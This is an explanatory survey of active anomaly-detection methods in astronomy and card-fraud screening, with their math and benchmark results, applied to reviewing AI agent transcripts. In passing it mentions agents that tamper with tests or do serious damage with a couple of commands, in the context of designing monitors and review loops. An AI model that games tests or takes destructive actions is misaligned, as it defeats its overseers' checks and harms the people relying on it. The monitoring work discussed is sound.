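Protege predicts interest with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the scores of any group of items as jointly normal random quantities, with a strong correlation between items that are close together in feature space and a weak one between items that are far apart. Once a person has scored some items, the model gives every other item x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which expresses its uncertainty:

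μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The list y holds the scores so far, measured from a baseline. K is the table of covariances between the scored items, k lists the covariances between x and each of them, and k(x, x) is the variance of x before any labels. I is the identity matrix. The term s² allows for noise in the scores, such as when a reviewer gives similar items different scores.

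With a single label, no noise and a starting variance of 1, the equations reduce to μ = ry and σ² = 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two items. If a reviewer scores a source two points above the baseline, the prediction for a close neighbor with r = 0.9 is 1.8 points above it, with an uncertainty (σ) of 0.44. For a distant source with r = 0.1, the prediction is only 0.2 points above the baseline, and the uncertainty is 0.99.

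Protege uses both numbers to decide what to show next. Its selection rule, called expected improvement, estimates how far an item's score is likely to exceed the best score so far. In its usual form it is

EI(x) = (μ − b − ε)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b − ε)/σ

where b is the best score so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Raising ε favors uncertain items. Suppose b is 5, source A has a prediction of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 0.6, and source B has a prediction of 3 and an uncertainty of 1. With ε = 0, A's value is 0.068 and B's is 0.008, so the reviewer sees A. With ε = 3, the setting in the paper, both values are tiny but B's is about 200 times larger, and the reviewer sees B.

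A session starts with ten sources spread evenly along the direction in which the features vary most. The reviewer scores them from 1 to 5, the model updates its predictions, and the reviewer scores the ten sources with the highest expected improvement next. At the end, the software sorts all the sources by predicted score.

Lochner had already scored all 1,031 sources in a test set, giving 86 of them a 4 or 5. After training on 100 of her scores, Protege placed 48 of the 86 in its top 100. The older method, with ellipse features, placed 32 there. Sorting by a simple measure of complexity placed 20, and random order would place eight. These counts don't include the work of scoring the 100 training sources, although some of those sources are probably also in the top 100.

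Changing ε made little difference to the number of interesting sources found, as long as it was above 0.5. Lochner and Rudnick point out that this may not hold for larger collections. In this test the reviewer labeled a tenth of the data, which would cover most regions under almost any selection rule. A company that reviews 50 transcripts a week can't label that large a share of its logs. Protege also slows down as labels accumulate, because the time needed to solve its equations grows with the cube of the number of labels. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026), which compares several of these tools, reports a practical limit of 1,800 labeled images on its hardware.

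On the full set of 6,161 sources, Lochner found about 80% of the first 200 that Protege presented interesting. The share fell to 37% for the next 100 and 9% for the 100 after that, and she stopped there. Lochner and Rudnick regard such a fall as a sign that further training has little value. That makes sense when the aim is a good list of interesting sources. Someone looking for novel failures might want to continue for a while, because the loop may reach less familiar regions only after it has presented most of the familiar kinds.

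Most of the interesting sources that Protege missed in the test set were missed because the network received images on a brightness scale that made faint, diffuse emission nearly invisible, while the people scoring them used a scale that brought it out. Before any sources reached the network or the scorers, a filter removed those that the detection software could describe with fewer than four blobs. This excluded a nearly perfect ring of star formation because its shape was too simple. A filter that kept only long or complicated transcripts could similarly discard a run in which an agent did serious damage with two commands.

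The method also depends on interest being reasonably consistent. Lochner, who was fairly new to radio galaxies, and Rudnick, who had decades of experience, each scored the same 100 random sources. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70, and only 12% differed by more than one point. They agreed much more than the Indonesian security analysts did, but they had often discussed which sources they found interesting. Reviewers of transcripts would probably need similar conversations.

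### Four million galaxies and one familiar class

Etsebeth, Lochner and colleagues (2023), in *Astronomaly at scale*, applied the original Astronomaly method to 3,884,404 galaxy images. The lead author labeled 10,000 of them in rounds of 2,000, which took several hours. The top 2,000 images from the isolation forest alone included one interesting source and 1,763 images that were artefacts or partly blanked out. After the five rounds of labeling, 1,635 of the top 2,000 were interesting.

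That is a hit rate of 82%, but the final list includes images the lead author had already labeled. Across all 10,000 labels, about one image in six received the top score, and nearly half received zero. The number of new finds in the top 2,000 dropped sharply after 4,000 labels.

Of the 1,635 finds, 1,609 (98%) were candidate mergers. Eight were candidate gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it, and 18 were oddities the team couldn't immediately identify.

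The labels explain much of this. The scoring guide gave merging galaxies a 5, the same score as lenses and unidentified objects, but gave galaxies with highly unusual shapes only a 4.

Mergers were also common enough to fill the list many times over. In a random sample of 5,000 images, 97 were interesting by the team's standard. At that rate, the full collection would hold about 75,000 such images, presumably mostly mergers, and fewer than 3% of them could fit in the top 2,000. Even a model that predicted these labels perfectly would have produced a list made up mostly of mergers.

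The same could easily happen with transcripts. If reviewers give top marks to agents that tamper with tests, and a collection contains thousands of such runs, the loop will keep returning tampering, and its hit rate would look excellent. Etsebeth and colleagues suggest removing the mergers with a second round of labeling or a trained classifier, so that the loop can return rarer objects. A classifier would do this without the deliberately false labels that the Microsoft researchers used. For transcripts, a monitor that counted the familiar failure separately would leave reviewers' time for the rest.

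Of the 18 oddities, seven appear to be galaxy groups that astronomers had already cataloged or galaxies that merely line up as seen from Earth. Others are real puzzles, including an object that is half red and half blue. The network received only gray images, so the object's colors can't have raised its rank, and a person had to notice them. Many of the 18 look like disturbed or crowded galaxies and may have ranked highly because they resembled mergers, an advantage that an oddity unlike a merger would not have had.

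The count of eight lens candidates is a poor estimate of how many lenses the survey contains, because feedback cannot recover items that an earlier filter has removed. Before the search, the team reduced 871 million sources to a manageable number by removing images that were too small, too faint or otherwise unsuitable. When they applied the same cuts to 342 known lens candidates, only 87 survived, and most of the rest were too small.

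### MeerKAT and the volunteers

Features also mattered in a test on light curves, which record a source's brightness over time. The ground truth came from *Bursts from Space* (2023), a project in which more than 1,000 volunteers looked for radio sources that flare, fade or vary. Ten volunteers saw each of 8,874 MeerKAT light curves. An astronomer checked the 381 that at least four volunteers had picked out, and confirmed 168 transients and variables, about 2% of all the light curves.

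Andersson, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning*, then tested how highly Astronomaly would rank the 168, which they called transients for simplicity. They compared two detectors and several sets of features. One of the researchers labeled roughly the top 2% of each ranking, or about 180 light curves, in around ten minutes. The table gives the share of the transients that fell in the top 10% of each ranking.

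| Features | Detector | Before labels | After labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard measures of variability | Local outlier factor | 14% | 16% |
| Two standard measures of variability | Isolation forest | 12% | 11% |
| General light-curve statistics | Local outlier factor | 52% | 52% |
| General light-curve statistics | Isolation forest | 42% | 45% |
| Wavelets (short wave patterns fitted to the curve) | Local outlier factor | 24% | 32% |
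| Wavelets | Isolation forest | 38% | 42% |
| Statistics and wavelets together | Local outlier factor | 38% | 51% |
| Statistics and wavelets together | Isolation forest | 34% | 37% |

Without any labels, the best combination of features and detector put more than half the transients in the top tenth of the list. The paper's abstract gives a difference between detectors of under one percentage point, but its detailed results show a gap of 10 points with light-curve statistics and 14 with wavelets. The choice of features still mattered more than the choice of detector. With the same detector, the best feature set found about 3.5 times as many transients as the worst.

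Labels helped most when the features were rich but the detector used them badly. With the combined set and the local outlier factor, labels raised the share of transients found by up to 20 percentage points in part of the list and by 13 at the 10% mark. That gain only matched the best unlabeled ranking, which labels didn't improve at that mark. Labels also couldn't make up for the weakness of the two standard measures, which did little better than chance. A list ranked by either measure has few transients near the top, so the reviewer has almost nothing to mark as interesting.

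If this carries over to transcripts, a team with little reviewing time should work on its features before refining its feedback loop. The best features also depended on how many light curves a reviewer could inspect. Someone able to inspect 30% of them would have done better with wavelets, which put 91% of the transients in the top 30% of the list.

The volunteers' verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Judging by the paper's counts, the volunteers missed 19 variable sources already known from earlier studies, mostly faint or hard to recognize. The detectors ranked these sources about as highly as many of the confirmed ones, but the evaluation counted them as ordinary.

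### AnomalyMatch and the Hubble archive

*AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to label images as normal or anomalous. The training data are five to ten labeled examples of the anomalies the user wants to find, some normal images and a large pool of unlabeled images.

The classifier also learns from the unlabeled images. The software makes a slightly altered copy of each one, for example by flipping it. If the classifier labels that copy with very high confidence, say 95% or more, the software temporarily adopts the label. It then distorts the same image heavily and trains the classifier to give the distorted version that label too. Between training sessions, a person reviews the images that the classifier rates as most anomalous and corrects its mistakes.

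After three such rounds on two benchmarks, 76% and 94% of the images in the top 1% were of the target kind. These are strong results from very few examples, but the benchmarks defined the target in advance. The paper presents the tool as a way to find anomalies that users define, rather than general statistical outliers. The tool could be useful soon after someone discovers a new agent failure, when they have three or four examples and don't know how many more the logs contain. It is less suited to discovering a new failure, because a confident early mistake about an unfamiliar item becomes training data.

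*Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes a search that began with three images labeled as anomalies. How the team prepared the data again affected what the search found. Each image was 150 pixels square, and the classifier gave low scores to some objects that filled the whole frame and showed little detail. The method for cutting out the images wasn't designed for faint, spread-out features, so the search may have missed "jellyfish" galaxies, whose gas trails behind them. The team also used the labels to train the classifier to give low scores to repeated fragments of the same object. Transcripts split into chunks could need similar treatment.

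### Recommending what the trainer had not considered

In the 2026 paper, Lochner claims that Protege not only saves time but can also learn a somewhat general sense of what is interesting and "recommend sources to a user that they may not have considered themselves". Anyone looking for novel failures would want this ability. However, the paper reports no new test of the claim, which rests on the 2024 Protege study, and it refers to that study as still in preparation.

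Some of the evidence is encouraging. Protege found a second source that looks like SAURON, although the two are far apart in feature space, so a search for SAURON's nearest neighbors would probably have missed it. A separate team had highlighted 23 sources from the same survey as interesting. Protege's data included 14 of them, and Protege ranked 13 of those in its top 2%. Lochner, who trained the model, had no part in choosing the team's sources.

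Lochner and Rudnick also looked again at four sources that Protege had scored high and people had scored low, and they changed their minds about three. One had a faint halo with a long filament, another had rib-like structures that they had missed, and the third was oddly asymmetric. These corrections are useful, but Lochner and Rudnick knew that Protege had scored the sources high, and people may well find something interesting in any image when they have reason to expect it. They also didn't take a second look at a comparable group that Protege had ranked low.

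The X-shaped galaxies are weaker evidence than they seem. Lochner and Rudnick say they didn't train Protege to find this shape, and three appeared among its top 260 sources. But the scoring guide for their test set lists X-shaped sources as an example of what deserves a 5. Lochner also did the scoring for the full search, and the paper doesn't say whether any of the 400 sources she scored had that shape.

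The way Protege produces its final list also limits the claim. During training, Protege can select a source because the model is uncertain about it, but the final list uses only the predicted score. For a source unlike any the reviewer has scored, that prediction falls back toward the baseline, and the list doesn't mark the source as unexplored.

So there is reasonable evidence that Protege can find objects that its trainer overlooked or that colleagues with similar interests would choose. It is still unclear whether it can find a kind of object that none of its labels describe. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would keep every example of one interesting class out of the training labels and measure how far down the ranking the first example of that class appears, with and without feedback.

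## Variable stars and sky alerts: comparing methods and experts

Lochner and her colleagues developed both Astronomaly and Protege. They tested the two methods on different collections, with different standards for what counted as interesting, so the hit rates can't show which method learns faster. In September 2026, *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* tested both on the same data, along with a third method, PineForest. PineForest comes from SNAD, an international team of astronomers who search sky surveys for unusual objects.

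### How PineForest learns

PineForest and Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD) both start from an isolation forest. AAD keeps the same trees and changes how much each leaf counts, while PineForest changes which trees are in the forest. *Coniferest* (Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for choosing the trees, and SNAD's *Source code for coniferest.pineforest* gives the default values.

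1. Grow 500 random trees.
2. Score each tree by how well it separates the items a reviewer has confirmed from those the reviewer has rejected.
3. Discard the 400 trees with the lowest scores.
4. Rank the whole collection with the remaining 100 trees, and show the reviewer the top item.
5. After the verdict, grow 400 new trees, add them to the 100 survivors, and return to step 2.

The score of a tree t is

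s(t) = Σ y_j d_t(x_j)

where d_t(x_j) is the depth at which item x_j ends up in the tree. The label y_j is −1 for a confirmed anomaly, +1 for a rejected item and 0 for an unlabeled one. A good tree isolates confirmed anomalies after a few cuts and leaves rejected items deep among their neighbors. If a tree puts a confirmed item at depth 3 and a rejected one at depth 8, its score is −3 + 8 = 5. A tree with depths of 7 and 4 scores −3, so PineForest would discard it first.

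The formula adds up depths without adjusting for how many labels of each kind there are, so rejections can dominate the score when they are the majority. Suppose a reviewer has confirmed one item and rejected nine. One tree puts the confirmed item at depth 3 and each rejected item at depth 6, and scores 54 − 3 = 51. Another puts the confirmed item at depth 8 and each rejected item at depth 7, and scores 63 − 8 = 55. The second tree scores higher, even though it makes the confirmed anomaly look more ordinary than the false alarms. The software has a setting for the relative weight of rejections, which is 1 by default. Reviewers of agent transcripts would probably reject far more items than they confirmed, so they would need to lower it.

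According to *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026), reviewers can also answer "unknown" when they can't judge an item. PineForest then removes the item from the collection. That is reasonable for a faint smudge in an image, but a transcript that puzzles a reviewer may contain a new kind of failure, so a team should pass it to someone else instead of removing it.

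In normal use, the method needs little reviewing time. In *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked*, Pruzhinskaya, Lavrukhina and colleagues (2025) inspected 400 light curves, about 1% of the total, in two 50-label sessions on each of four patches of sky. They found six variable stars that no catalog listed, all of which appear to belong to known types.

### Three methods on the same data

The 2026 comparison used two data sets. The first contained 430,431 light curves from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a California survey that repeatedly photographs the northern sky. Each light curve had 11 features, and the target was any variable star, one whose brightness changes. The second contained 283,354 images of galaxies from Euclid, a European space telescope. Each image had 41 features, of which 25 came from a neural network and 16 were direct measurements, such as size, asymmetry and color. The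 target was any galaxy that was merging with another or looked disturbed.

Within each data set, all three methods used the same features, received 100 labels and retrained after every label. The researchers then inspected the next 100 recommendations without further training.

| Result | PineForest | Protege | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars in the first 100 light curves | 78 | 83 | 38 |
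| Artefacts in the first 100 light curves | 20 | 14 | 54 |
| Variable stars in the next 100 | 56 | 86 | 3 |
| Uncataloged variable-star candidates in all 200 | 39 | 15 | 12 |
| Disturbed galaxies in the first 100 images | 70 | 19 | 29 |
| Disturbed galaxies in the next 100 | 43 | 22 | 23 |

Protege did best on light curves and worst on images. The study doesn't establish why, because the two data sets differed in the number of features, the target and the amount of junk, and any of these could explain the result.

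One factor is the number of features. Protege predicts interest from distances in feature space. With 41 features, two disturbed galaxies can be far apart simply because they differ in size and color, so a label on one is little help in predicting interest in the other. PineForest can keep the trees that happen to split on the few features that matter. The researchers also ran Protege with a setting that favors items whose predicted interest is uncertain, and after 100 labels there would be more such items with 41 features than with 11.

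Artefacts may also have contributed, particularly to Astronomaly's poor result on light curves. The researchers removed 43,288 images before the image test, mainly to get rid of artefacts, but the light curves still contained many. Astronomaly keeps odd items near the top of its ranking if they are far from any labelled item, so when artefacts are diverse, rejecting some leaves others near the top. After 100 labels, 97 of its next 100 recommendations were artefacts.

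The methods also had different starting points, since Astronomaly and Protege began from the same isolation forest and PineForest used its own version. In a later experiment on the light curves, 50 known stars of one type had a median rank of 57 in PineForest's starting list and 1,199 in the list from the shared forest. This head start doesn't easily explain the image result, because PineForest found few disturbed galaxies early on and pulled ahead later. The paper reports only one session for each method on each data set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

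The counts of uncataloged stars are more relevant to the search for new kinds of failure than the hit rates. In 200 inspections, Protege found 169 variable stars and PineForest found 134, but PineForest found 39 that weren't in the catalog, compared with Protege's 15. So a method can have a higher hit rate but make fewer discoveries. However, the 39 are candidates that a person judged by eye, and they are new members of a familiar class.

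### When earlier labels help

A company that has reviewed transcripts for a year would want to reuse its old labels. The 2026 comparison tested such reuse by giving each method the 100 labels from one of the first sessions and then running it for another 100 inspections. The table shows how many target objects each method found.

| Data | Method | No earlier labels | PineForest's labels | Protege's labels | Astronomaly's labels |
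|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves | PineForest | 78 | 54 | 56 | 50 |
| Light curves | Protege | 83 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Light curves | Astronomaly | 38 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Images | PineForest | 70 | 62 | 54 | 60 |
| Images | Protege | 19 | 30 | 22 | 15 |
| Images | Astronomaly | 29 | 17 | 23 | 11 |

Earlier labels raised the count in only four of the 18 combinations, all of them with Protege. This comparison may be unfair to reusing labels. If the second session skipped items that already had labels, as such software normally does, the easiest finds were no longer available. A better baseline is how many targets each method found in its next 100 recommendations when it stopped learning. By this measure, continuing PineForest with its own earlier labels made little difference on light curves (54 targets against 56) and helped considerably on images (62 against 43).

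The mix of labels affected the results, but no simple rule explains all of them. Astronomaly's light-curve labels included 54 artefacts and only 38 variable stars. With those labels, PineForest found slightly fewer variable stars and more quasars and other active galaxies, perhaps because it had mainly learned to avoid artefacts. Protege did as well with Astronomaly's labels as with its own, which included 83 variable stars.

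For the images, Protege's results probably depended on which galaxies were labelled as well as on how many of them were targets. The paper suggests that Protege may benefit from a starting set rich in targets, and Protege's best result came from PineForest's labels, which included 70 disturbed galaxies. But Astronomaly's labels included 29 and led to only 15 finds, while Protege's own labels included 19 and led to 22.

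A further experiment gave all three methods 15 examples of RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate regularly, usually in less than a day. This time each method followed its normal routine, so PineForest retrained after every new label, while the other two retrained once, after 100. RR Lyrae stars then made up 59 of Protege's top 100, 46 of the 100 objects that PineForest showed during its session, and four of Astronomaly's top 100. Of 50 RR Lyrae stars that weren't among the examples, the share ranked in the top 100 rose from 4% to 96% for Protege, from 58% to 98% for PineForest, and from 4% to 6% for Astronomaly. Every session included the 15 examples, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the 100 new labels.

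Semenikhin and colleagues did include such a control. They searched ten patches of sky for supernovae with PineForest, inspecting 30 candidates in each patch under each setup. In some setups they supplied examples of known supernovae. In some they added a 48th feature, a score from a classifier that they had trained to recognize supernovae. Adding up their results gives these totals for 300 inspections:

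| Setup | Supernovae found |
|---|---|
| PineForest with the original 47 features | 7 |
| With examples | 14 |
| With the classifier's score as a feature | 4 |
| With examples and the classifier's score | 45 |
| Classifier's ranking alone, without PineForest | 44 |

The increase from 7 to 14 was not statistically significant, but combining examples with the new feature made a large difference. The way PineForest works may explain this. A random tree has only a one in 48 chance of using the new feature at each cut, so the feature has little influence without labels. Labels let PineForest keep the trees that use it, but without a suitable feature there are few good trees to keep.

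The last row shows that PineForest found almost exactly as many supernovae, a known class, as the classifier alone. Semenikhin and colleagues say they want to use the method for much rarer objects, such as gravitational lenses, but this experiment didn't test that. For agent transcripts, the result suggests that old labels of a known failure are mainly useful for building a monitor.

### A hybrid search of 10,000 images

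*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* ends with a larger search that combined two of the methods. One astronomer first labeled 1,800 Euclid images that Protege selected, which was the most Protege could handle. PineForest then used those labels to continue the search, and the astronomer inspected another 8,200 images.

The search produced 799 galaxies with unusual shapes. The astronomer sorted them into eight categories that she devised as she went. She and a colleague then reviewed them, rejecting some and moving others to different categories. The final counts add up to 762: 270 merging or interacting galaxies, 202 ring galaxies, 52 with a jellyfish-like tail on one side, 29 gravitational lenses or candidates, seven rings that probably formed in collisions, and 202 peculiar galaxies that fit none of these categories.

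This is much more varied than Etsebeth and colleagues' list, which was almost all mergers after the same number of labels. The two searches used different telescopes and counted their finds differently, so the method may not explain the difference. The reviewer's standard probably mattered too, because she accepted any unusual shape.

The search was broad enough to find 12 convincing lenses without any information about what a lens looks like, but astronomers already knew all 12. The nine candidates missing from the Euclid lens catalogs are all weaker. The two astronomers also found lenses and rings hard to tell apart at first, and reclassified four rings as lenses and five lenses as rings.

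The study doesn't show that the combination works better than either method alone. It didn't run PineForest or Protege by itself for 10,000 images, or inspect a random sample to see how common unusual galaxies are. In the smaller test on images, PineForest had its lowest count, 54, when it used Protege's labels. The second inspection covered only the 799 finds, so it couldn't correct mistakes among the 9,201 images the astronomer had rejected.

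### Fink: ten alerts a night

These experiments each relied on one or two people's judgment, but Fink, a service that filters telescope alerts for astronomers, collects judgments from many. ZTF sends it about 200,000 alerts on a typical night, each marking a point in the sky that has changed. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fink ranks the alerts with isolation forests and sends the ten most anomalous to experts each night through Slack and Telegram. That makes 70 a week, not far from the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic review.

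In its first year, starting in January 2023, the system led to 30 previously unreported supernova candidates and nine new dwarf novae, which are stars that flare up as they pull gas from a companion. It also flagged a supernova whose spectra match no single standard type. These discoveries appear to come from the anomaly score alone, since *Unveiling Rare Astrophysical Events in the Fink Broker* (Pruzhinskaya, 2024) still presented learning from feedback as new in May 2024.

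Most of the supernovae were found because of an error in the reference images. ZTF detects changes by subtracting an older image of the same patch of sky from each new one. In 29 cases, the telescope had taken the older image while a supernova was shining, so the later images showed a source that had vanished. The paper lists these events both as discoveries and as contaminants. Reviewers who had learned to reject anything with a processing error would have thrown away these 29 supernova candidates. A broken transcript could also be worth checking, because the agent might have broken it.

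Fink now also collects feedback through a public Telegram bot, where volunteers mark an alert as anomalous with a thumbs up or ordinary with a thumbs down. Thirty-one volunteers had given 789 reactions to alerts in red light and 744 to alerts in green light by January 27, 2026. The team uses these reactions to retrain the model with AAD.

The only reported test of the retrained model used eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light. Every expert who reacted to one had marked it as ordinary, and after retraining most of these binaries dropped out of the top ranks. But these were the same alerts the experts had rejected, so the test shows that the model learned from its labels but doesn't show that it finds better anomalies.

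For most other types of object, the verdicts were mixed. Dwarf novae were the most common type both among the alerts that experts marked as anomalous and among those they marked as ordinary. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues conclude that experts share no definition of an anomaly and plan to build a separate model for each expert.

### Pooled or personal models

*SNAD* explains that experts disagree because what counts as an anomaly depends on who is looking. A supernova specialist could overlook an odd feature in the light curve of a Cepheid (a type of pulsating star) that a Cepheid expert would recognize immediately. The definition also depends on the task. In one SNAD search, 68% of the outliers were artefacts and therefore a nuisance, but the team later used PineForest to search for artefacts because it needed examples to train other software.

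A pooled model handles such differences badly. If two volunteers give opposite verdicts on similar dwarf novae, no set of AAD weights can fit both verdicts. The ranking of dwarf novae then depends on who happened to react. More labels from the same people wouldn't solve the problem, because their disagreement isn't random noise.

The Cepheid example shows how this could affect discovery. If one expert recognizes something new and five others give similar objects a thumbs down, a pooled model would probably rank all of those objects lower, while a personal model would show that expert more of them. Personal models would also spread people's attention across more alerts. Thirty-one volunteers, each with their own list of ten, could see up to 310 different alerts a night.

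The main drawback is that each model has fewer labels to learn from. Fink's 789 reactions in red light come to about 25 per volunteer, spread over many types of object. Each expert would have to reject eclipsing binaries and artefacts that others had already rejected. Fewer people would also see each alert, so there would be fewer second opinions. A personal model also learns its owner's blind spots. If the supernova specialist keeps rejecting odd Cepheids, the model will show that person fewer of them.

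A compromise would be to pool the verdicts that people agree on and keep the rest personal. SNAD has already built the shared part. The team trained a classifier on a few thousand labeled objects, about half of them artefacts, and added its output as a feature for the learning algorithm. This greatly reduced the number of artefacts among the outliers in the regions where artefacts were most common. The system could then use each expert's own verdicts to choose what to show them from the remainder.

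For transcripts, reviewers could share their rejections of broken logs and repeated jobs, while a security engineer and a specialist in test tampering could each train their own ranking. The software would need to record who gave each verdict, which would also let a team find and discuss the transcripts its reviewers disagreed about. It is unknown whether this arrangement would uncover more new failures than a single pooled model. In 2024 slides, Pruzhinskaya called the first tests of personal models promising, but the 2026 Fink paper gives no results for them.

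## Card fraud: learning only from the cases investigators open

Fraud teams have more reliable labels than Fink does. Astronomers can reasonably disagree about whether a star is interesting, but whether a card payment is fraudulent is a matter of fact, and an investigator can usually find out by phoning the cardholder. However, fraud teams get prompt labels only for the payments they check, which are the ones their software already rates as risky. Researchers can measure some of the effects of this selection, because victims later report many of the frauds that the software missed.

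### Prompt and delayed labels

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how such a system works, based on one their industrial partner runs. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds. Other rules and a classifier then score the payments that went through, and investigators look into the riskiest. They phone each cardholder and label the card's recent payments as genuine or fraudulent, and the classifier can learn from these labels at the end of the day. In the experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day.

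Labels for all other payments come later. Cardholders dispute some of these payments, often weeks afterwards, when they read their statements. If nobody disputes a payment within a fixed period, such as a month, the system treats it as genuine, although it may be fraud the cardholder never noticed.

Labels that arrive quickly are valuable because fraudsters keep changing their methods, but these labels are a biased sample. The classifier selected those cards because it scored them as risky, so fraud is far more common among them than in the full data, where it makes up about 0.2% of payments. The labels also depend on the classifier's earlier scores, because a payment that scored low yesterday usually has no label for the classifier to learn from today.

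Delayed labels are far more numerous, so a model trained on both kinds together learns little from the prompt ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one random forest on each kind and combined their outputs:

P(x) = αP_F(x) + (1 − α)P_D(x)

P_F(x) is the probability that payment x is fraudulent according to the model trained on prompt labels, and P_D(x) is the same probability according to the model trained on delayed labels. The weight α was 0.5, and adjusting it daily helped very little. There are well over 100,000 payments a day, so only those that both models rate as very risky reach the investigators.

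The study used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. The table gives daily averages for the larger of its two data sets, with delayed labels arriving after a week. The last column is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Fraud ranked above genuine payment |
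|---|---|---|
| Prompt and delayed, in separate models | 37 | 94% |
| Prompt only | 32 | 87% |
| All recent labels, as if they arrived at once | 30 | 96% |
| Prompt and delayed, in one model | 25 | 91% |
| Delayed only | 25 | 94% |

Separating the labels is a simple change, but it raised the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks from 25 to 37. The gain on the other data set was similar.

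The model trained only on prompt labels is the closest match to a feedback loop on agent transcripts, which would normally have no other labels. It did well at the top of the list but had the worst ranking overall, presumably because it had seen few ordinary payments. Investigators would never check the frauds it ranked low, so the researchers could measure the problem only because they also had the delayed labels.

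They also tried a standard remedy for biased samples, called importance weighting. It multiplies the influence of each training example by

w = P(selected) / P(selected | x, y)

where y is the label, so examples that were unlikely to enter the sample count for more. This made the prompt-label model worse, reducing its finds from 32 to 26 per 100 checks. The riskiest payments are the most likely to enter the sample, so they received the lowest weights, and the model learned less from the examples most relevant to its task. Weighting also can't supply examples of a kind of payment that nobody ever checks.

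### Which payments to check

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues tested whether investigators should use some of their checks for exploration. They replayed 12 million payments from 60 days, allowing 100 checks a day. The baseline used all 100 on the riskiest payments. The alternatives used 95 on those and chose the other five at random, by the classifier's uncertainty, by a mixture of the two, or with a method that used no labels.

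None of the alternatives found more fraud than the baseline, and random choice and the method without labels did significantly worse. Carcillo and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of fraud and the small exploration budget, and the fraud rates support this explanation. Five random checks a day add up to 300 over the whole trial, which would find 0.6 frauds on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. Checking uncertain cases was little better. In data on 2.4 million cards, only 0.35% of cards scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99.

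Giving the classifier more examples of ordinary payments, without checking them, did help. Each day, the software picked 1,000 random payments and labeled them all as genuine, though about two of them would be fraudulent. This improved the precision of the top 100 by 5.84%. Combining it with five checks of uncertain payments gave a 5.15% improvement. Labeling 2% of each day's payments this way, or about 4,000, worked even better.

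Labelling unread transcripts "harmless" in the same way would probably help a classifier find more of a known agent failure, since nearly all unread transcripts are harmless. But it could make a novel failure harder to find, because every transcript of that kind would be labelled "harmless" without a reviewer having read it.

Like the security benchmarks, the trial counted frauds without separating them by kind, so it doesn't show that exploration is useless for finding new kinds. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which uncertain items helped a classifier adapt to changes near its boundary, while random items were better for detecting changes far from it. A new kind of failure could easily appear far from the boundary.

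*Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) describes an algorithm that chooses among several query strategies and adjusts each one's probability of use according to whether that strategy finds fraud. This suits the goal of catching as much fraud as possible, but the algorithm would soon use a strategy that found familiar fraud in every third check far more often than one that found a new kind of fraud once in 500 checks.

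### Selective labels

Fraud teams face the selective labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that person. The released defendants aren't a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone else.

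Suppose reviewers open 50 of 1,000 transcripts and find ten failures. The failure rate among the opened transcripts is 20%. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 950 are failures, to 96%, if all of them are. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the unopened transcripts. The assumption that they resemble opened ones with the same features fails if reviewers chose partly on something the features don't record, such as an odd tone in the agent's reasoning.

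Blocking a payment also hides its outcome, because the customer then has nothing to dispute and the company doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports a field test at the payments company Ant International that, for this reason, separated scoring from blocking in one of the company's businesses. In the first stage, the 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included 29.8% of all payments that proved to be risky, compared with 7.4% for a regularly refitted tree model. Agent developers who block risky commands have a similar problem, because the transcript then doesn't show what the command would have done.

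*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling some of the gaps by learning from decisions on which experts consistently agree. According to the paper, such agreement doesn't guarantee that the experts are right. If every reviewer dismisses a new kind of failure for the same reason, this method would teach the software to dismiss it too.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods for evaluating systems with such data. The methods' developers demonstrated them in criminal justice.

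### How past finds attract more attention

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how selective labels can concentrate attention on one group. The paper is about software that sends police to places where earlier patrols found crime, but its model also fits a reviewer who divides time between groups of transcripts based on what earlier reviews found in each.

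Suppose that 10% of the transcripts in group A contain a failure and 11% of those in group B do. An urn contains one ball for each past find, marked A or B. The reviewer repeats these steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its letter and put it back.
2. Open a transcript from that group.
3. If it contains a failure, add another ball with the same letter.

Let p be A's current share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the two failure rates. The chance of adding an A ball in one round is pλ_A, and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − p)λ_B. A's expected share of new finds is therefore

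pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

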